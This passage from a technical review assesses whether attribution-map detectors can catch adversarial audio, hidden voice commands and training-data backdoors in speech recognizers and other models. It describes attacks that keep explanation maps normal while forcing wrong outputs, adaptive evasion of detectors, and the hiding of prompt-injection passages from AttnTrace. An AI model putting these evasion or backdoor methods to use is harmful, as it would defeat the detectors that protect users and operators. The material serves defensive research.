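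Detection depends on the size of the perturbation as well as its position. *PASA* (2024) describes a detector that adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the classifier's raw scores or its integrated-gradients map change by an unusual amount. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it had an AUC of 0.98 for PGD attacks that could change every pixel by up to a quarter of the full brightness range. The AUC fell to 0.59 when the attacks had to keep the total change small instead, which made the perturbations about 34 times smaller. Very quiet audio perturbations could be hard to detect for the same reason, although they still have to be strong enough to change a whole sentence.

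It is hard to predict whether a map-based detector would catch transferred attacks. An attack built on one model has to work despite the differences between that model and the recognizer, so the attacker may use a larger perturbation and push the input well past the decision boundary. The larger perturbation should be easier to see in the pauses, but the extra distance from the boundary can hide other signs. *PASA* reports that attacked CIFAR-10 photographs changed less than benign ones under random noise, and that the strongest attacks changed least because they lay far from the boundary. On handwritten digits, the attacked images changed more. A detector based on instability would therefore need a different rule for each dataset.

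Commands can be hidden from people in two main ways. An ultrasonic command is too high-pitched for people to hear, but the microphone's electronics can turn it into an ordinary audio signal. The recognizer then receives a recording that contains speech, so its map should look like that of speech. A garbled command sounds like noise to people but keeps the cues that the recognizer uses. Its map might look slightly odd, but there's no strong reason to expect it to stand out.

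Attribution maps can help with synthetic speech if they explain a model trained to tell fake voices from real ones, rather than the speech recognizer. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) applies integrated gradients to such detectors, adds up the scores at each moment, and averages them over about 120 milliseconds. People then inspect the peaks and label the likely cue, such as a breath, a silence, codec noise or a brief glitch. These cues are unlikely to help a recognizer choose letters, so a service worried about cloned voices needs a separate detector.

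### Triggers planted in training

An attacker who can slip altered recordings into a recognizer's training data can plant a backdoor, so that the recognizer works normally until it hears a trigger. In *GhostWord*, Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues (2026) planted noise triggers of about 0.4 seconds that each change a single word, for example from "denied" to "allowed". The triggers worked 89.3% of the time on average in Whisper and two other recognizers, with English and Lithuanian speech.

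Each trigger lies under a spoken word and is at least 22 decibels quieter than it, so cutting out the passages without speech doesn't remove the trigger. This position could also make the attribution map look normal. If the recognizer writes "allowed" because of a trigger under "denied", the highest scores should fall when the speaker said that word, as they should in a benign recording. A detector would have to detect that the scores fall on the wrong frequencies or don't fit the sounds of "allowed". This is an inference, because Nafez and colleagues' main tests used defenses that retrain the recognizer. Those defenses reduced the attack's success rate to 29.1% but raised the word error rate on clean speech from 21.5% to 45.0%.

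Visible triggers in images usually do show up in maps. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) confirms this for a trigger patch, but also shows that an attacker can train a classifier so that the trigger changes the label while the map looks as if no trigger were present. This attack requires more access than GhostWord. The attacker fine-tunes the model itself, as *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) explains, whereas Nafez and colleagues assume an attacker who can only add training data. The risk is therefore greatest for a company that downloads a finished recognizer from a source it can't vouch for.

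Some audio triggers, such as the echo of a particular room, change the entire recording, so a map has no single place to highlight. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) detects triggers without maps. It alters each recording in two ways, one that should preserve its meaning and one that should destroy it. A trigger can make the model change its answer after the first alteration or keep it after the second. The average AUC was 0.979 across seven attacks on audio classifiers. The method needs only the model's answers, so it would also work for someone using a model through another company's service.

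### Moving the map without changing the output

Kitłowski and colleagues (2026) gave the clearest demonstration that attackers can manipulate attribution maps of audio. They distorted the Grad-CAM and LRP maps of three song classifiers without changing the predicted labels, using 100 recordings from SONICS, a collection of real and AI-generated songs. One classifier, VGGish, is a convolutional network that detects local patterns in a spectrogram. The other two, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST) and SpecTTTra, use attention, and SpecTTTra is specialized for patterns that span long stretches of a song.

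The researchers tried three attacks. One did not account for how the result would sound, one pushed the highest scores toward a chosen region, and their own kept the noise close to the threshold of hearing. The table gives the median sound quality for their own attack, with the best possible value of each measure in brackets. For the last column, they ranked the nine combinations of model and attack on each recording, then averaged each model's ranks over all three attacks. A low rank means the maps were easy to manipulate.

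| Model | PESQ (4.5) | STOI (1) | ViSQOL (5) | PEAQ (0) | Zimtohrli (5) | CDPAM (1) | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 4.06 | 0.987 | 4.64 | −2.00 | 4.42 | 0.989 | 3.00 |
| VGGish | 4.43 | 0.997 | 4.89 | −0.41 | 4.62 | 0.995 | 4.17 |
| SpecTTTra | 3.77 | 0.960 | 4.15 | −2.55 | 3.79 | 0.981 | 7.83 |

Five of the six measures suggest that the songs still sounded good. The attack that didn't account for sound quality scored only about 2.8 on PESQ. PEAQ gives less support to the claim that listeners wouldn't notice. The typical result for two of the three models was at or below −2, which means "slightly annoying" (−1 means perceptible but not annoying). Kitłowski and colleagues report no listening test. The ranking also shows only which combinations moved the maps more, not how far the maps moved.

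How easily a map could be moved also depended on the recording. The ten songs whose maps were easiest to move tended to be dense rock or electronic music, which can mask a lot of noise. The ten hardest were sparser, with frequent silences and large changes in loudness. Clean speech has many pauses, so it might be harder to attack this way, while speech recorded on a busy street might be easier.

Similar attacks exist for images. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) moved the attribution scores of CLIP, a model that connects images and text, to a chosen region without changing the model's predictions. They needed only partial knowledge of the system.

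A manipulation that makes the map look odd but leaves the output unchanged is likely to cause a false alarm. An attacker could exploit this by sending harmless recordings that set off the detector until its operators ignore it. To get a false transcript past the detector, an attacker instead needs a wrong output with an ordinary map.

### A wrong output with an ordinary map

Jha and colleagues, whose detector masks the highest-scoring pixels, argued in 2019 that an attacker would have to fool the classifier and its attributions together. They reported that the attacks they tested, including PGD and C&W, couldn't do this, but those attacks were designed only to change the label. A few months earlier, in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) had built an attack designed to fool both.

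The attack, ADV², searches for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label and a chosen map. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two ImageNet classifiers and four ways of making maps, using 1,000 correctly classified photographs for each classifier. It produced the chosen label in 96% to 100% of cases. They measured the overlap between each altered photograph's map and the original's by dividing the area that both maps highlighted by the area that either highlighted. This overlap averaged more than 0.5 for all four methods and more than 0.9 for one of them. The attack could also make the map highlight a random patch or resemble the map of a photograph from an unrelated class.

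ADV² could evade another kind of detector at the same time. Feature squeezing simplifies an image, for example by smoothing it, and checks whether the label changes, much as WaveGuard does with transcripts. Feature squeezing with smoothing caught 99% of the attacks aimed at one map method, but only 3.4% after Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to the smoothing. The maps remained just as close to the originals. Adding a second detector therefore may not stop an attacker who knows about both.

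Saliency maps were the hardest of the four to imitate. One reason may be that an attack uses the gradient to change the label, which makes it difficult to leave the gradient map alone. For integrated gradients, Zhang and colleagues also derive a mathematical link between the two aims. A simple version follows from the fact that these scores add up to the output minus a fixed baseline value. If $m_i(x)$ is the score of feature $i$ for an output $f$, then changing the input from $x$ to $x'$ must change the map by at least as much as the output:

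$$\sum_i|m_i(x')-m_i(x)|\;\ge\;|f(x')-f(x)|$$

Suppose an attack raises the probability of "spider" from 0.02 to 0.98. The scores in the map for "spider" must then change by at least 0.96 in total. However, the formula compares two maps for "spider", while a detector maps whichever label wins. Before the attack, it would have mapped "dog", also with a probability of 0.98, and the formula allows that map to match the later one for "spider". The same applies to an attack that turns a confident "g" into a confident "d".

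*PASA* includes one of the few tests of an attribution-based detector against an attacker who knows how it works. The attacker tried to match the benign input's attribution map and raw scores while keeping the wrong label. Every attack still fooled the classifier, with perturbations hardly larger than before, and the detector's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.69. If the detector's scores for benign and adversarial inputs followed two bell curves of equal width, its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate would fall from about 72% to 5%. The attack took 28 seconds per image instead of 0.065, which is a minor obstacle for someone preparing a single recording.

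*PASA* presents the remaining performance of 0.69 as a sign of robustness, and the maps did still differ somewhat, with an overlap of only 43%. But the attack tried to match the map without added noise, while the detector measures how much the map changes when it adds noise. An attack aimed directly at that change could well do better, so 0.69 may be too optimistic.

Detectors that looked strong at first have failed in this way before. AmI, a detector for face recognition, finds the neurons that matter most, strengthens them and flags an image if the answer changes. *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) showed that even untargeted attacks that weren't designed to evade AmI reduced its detection rate to 0%. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) found that AmI still worked against Carlini's attack with other settings,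 but was very sensitive to those settings. This is a weakness because a defender has to choose them before knowing the attack.

An attacker may not need the model's internals to evade a map-based detector. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) describes attacks that use no gradients from the target image classifier and produce class activation maps that were hard to tell from benign ones. A company can't assume that hiding its speech recognizer's weights will keep its map-based detector safe.

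*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) covers the closest parallel to audio in structure, time series (measurements taken in sequence). It reports attacks that changed the prediction while the explanation stayed on its original region. In one test, the attacks succeeded 95% of the time and the maps matched the intended region well, with a score of 0.713 out of 1. Integrated gradients were harder to control. On one dataset, the match was 0.334, compared with 0.183 for an ordinary PGD attack that didn't try to control the map.

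These classifiers all make one decision per input. A speech recognizer outputs many letters or tokens, so an attacker would have to keep all of their maps looking normal at once, and a perturbation that works for one letter also affects its neighbors. That should make the attack harder, but if the detector reduces all the maps to one number, the attacker only has to keep that number in the normal range.

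### When attribution is hard to hide

In audio, the best evidence on informed attackers comes from the attention-based detector for audio-language models. Its detection rate fell to 69% when the attacker limited how much of the model's attention the attack drew. Chen and colleagues found that this weakened the attack only slightly, lowering their measure of its success by no more than 0.10. Benign and adversarial recordings also became much harder to separate. The detector remained somewhat useful, though, and attacks that drew less attention were less successful.

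The evidence in the defender's favor is stronger for text. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) finds the passages responsible for a language model's harmful answer. It measures the attention from the answer's words to the most important words in each passage, then averages the results over random selections of passages.

AttnTrace was then tested against malicious passages written to control the answer without attracting attention. To make the attack easier, the test limited the defender to one layer of the model, so the attacker had to fool only that layer. Attacks that pursued both aims worked in 94% to 98% of cases, but AttnTrace identified the malicious passage in every successful one. It was very hard to push a scaled measure of attention to the malicious passage below about 0.3 while keeping the attack effective, whereas clean passages usually scored below 0.1. When the attacker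 optimized only for low attention, the success rate fell to 28% or 62%, depending on where the optimized text was placed.

Splitting an instruction into four pieces and scattering them through the text hid it more effectively. Across three datasets, the five highest-ranked passages included 77% to 87% of the pieces. The ten highest-ranked included 88% to 98%, but more than half of those ten passages were harmless.

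Attention may have been hard to hide because a short malicious passage can influence the answer only if the model draws information from it through attention. Much the same is true of a muting segment placed before speech. A saliency map can miss an influential passage, because a derivative can be small even for a feature that the output depends on, for example when the output's probability is already close to 1.

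The result may not carry over to noise throughout a recording, which has no separate passage for a method to single out. Audio also gives an attacker finer control than text, because each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio can change by a tiny amount, while text changes by at least a word or word piece. Wang and colleagues start from an answer already known to be harmful. Ranking the passages behind it is easier than deciding whether an unknown recording is an attack, because a ranking needs no threshold and can't raise a false alarm on a benign input.

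### Using several attribution methods

An attack that keeps the map looking ordinary under one attribution method often fails to do so under another. Zhang and colleagues designed ADV² attacks for saliency maps, then made maps with the other three methods. Those maps differed from the benign ones about as much as they did under a plain PGD attack. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) similarly found that attacks on guided backpropagation didn't transfer well to LRP.

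This suggests averaging several maps or giving them all to one detector. In an example from the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), an attack manipulated a guided backpropagation map, but the average of maps from three other methods resisted it better. The attack left the label unchanged, so the example doesn't show that averaging would expose a wrong output. *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023) comes closer to that by giving a detector of adversarial images four kinds of map, including saliency and LRP, chosen to be as different as possible.

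Zhang and colleagues proposed combining explanation methods but didn't test it, and they point out that an informed attacker can target all the methods at once. An attacker who can alter the model has an even easier task. According to *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019), attacks that alter the model carry over to all the explanation methods it considers.

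The methods would also have to produce different maps. LRP and gradient times input, for example, can produce identical ones. Saliency and a masking method such as LIME would be a better pair for a speech recognizer, although masking takes more computation. Using the masking method only on recordings that a faster check has flagged would save computation, but any attack that evaded the faster check would never be checked with the masking method.

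### Randomness

A detector that makes random choices is harder for an attacker to plan for. *ViTGuard* (2024) hides random parts of an image, reconstructs them, and compares the classifier's attention and internal summary of the image before and after. Without the detector, the informed attack fooled the classifier on 55.8% of images in one collection and 42.4% in another. The paper reports that the attack failed to get past the full detector and gives the random masking as one reason. However, the attack often failed even without the detector, and ViTGuard examines attention rather than attribution maps.

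Randomness alone isn't enough to protect a detector. *PASA* also adds random noise to every image, and its AUC still fell to 0.69. Attackers can optimize for the average result over many random choices, so a convincing test has to include an attacker who does this.

A detector for a speech recognizer could randomly choose which frames to silence or which attribution method to use. It would need either a separate threshold for each choice or one that works for all of them, and the randomness would widen the normal range of scores for benign recordings. Randomization could therefore lower the detection rate for ordinary attacks while giving some protection against attacks designed with knowledge of the detector.

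### Smoother models

Another option is to change the model so that its maps are more stable, but this can lower ordinary accuracy. In Bhusal and colleagues' 2026 experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD attacks from 4.8% to 54.3% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5%. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, ordinary accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%. The maps changed less under random noise but varied more relative to the output. To counter this, Bhusal and colleagues added a step that blurs the network's internal features. Blurring recovered more than half of the lost stability on clothing images but almost none on CIFAR-10, where their instability score for saliency maps rose from 2.33 to 2.55 after adversarial training and fell only to 2.54 with blurring.

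They didn't test whether this training makes attacks easier to detect, and it could make them harder to detect. If it makes the gradient change more slowly between nearby inputs, benign maps should vary less, but an attack should also change the map less. Detection would improve only if the normal variation shrank more than the effect of the attack.

Another defense is to retrain the method that makes the maps. One of Zhang and colleagues' four methods uses a separate network to draw them. After they retrained this network on ADV² attacks, the maps of attacked images again looked clearly different from benign ones, while the maps of benign images hardly changed. This is the most direct evidence for a defense here, but it covers only one method, tested on images. Retraining wouldn't work for plain saliency, LRP or SHAP, which have no map-drawing network.
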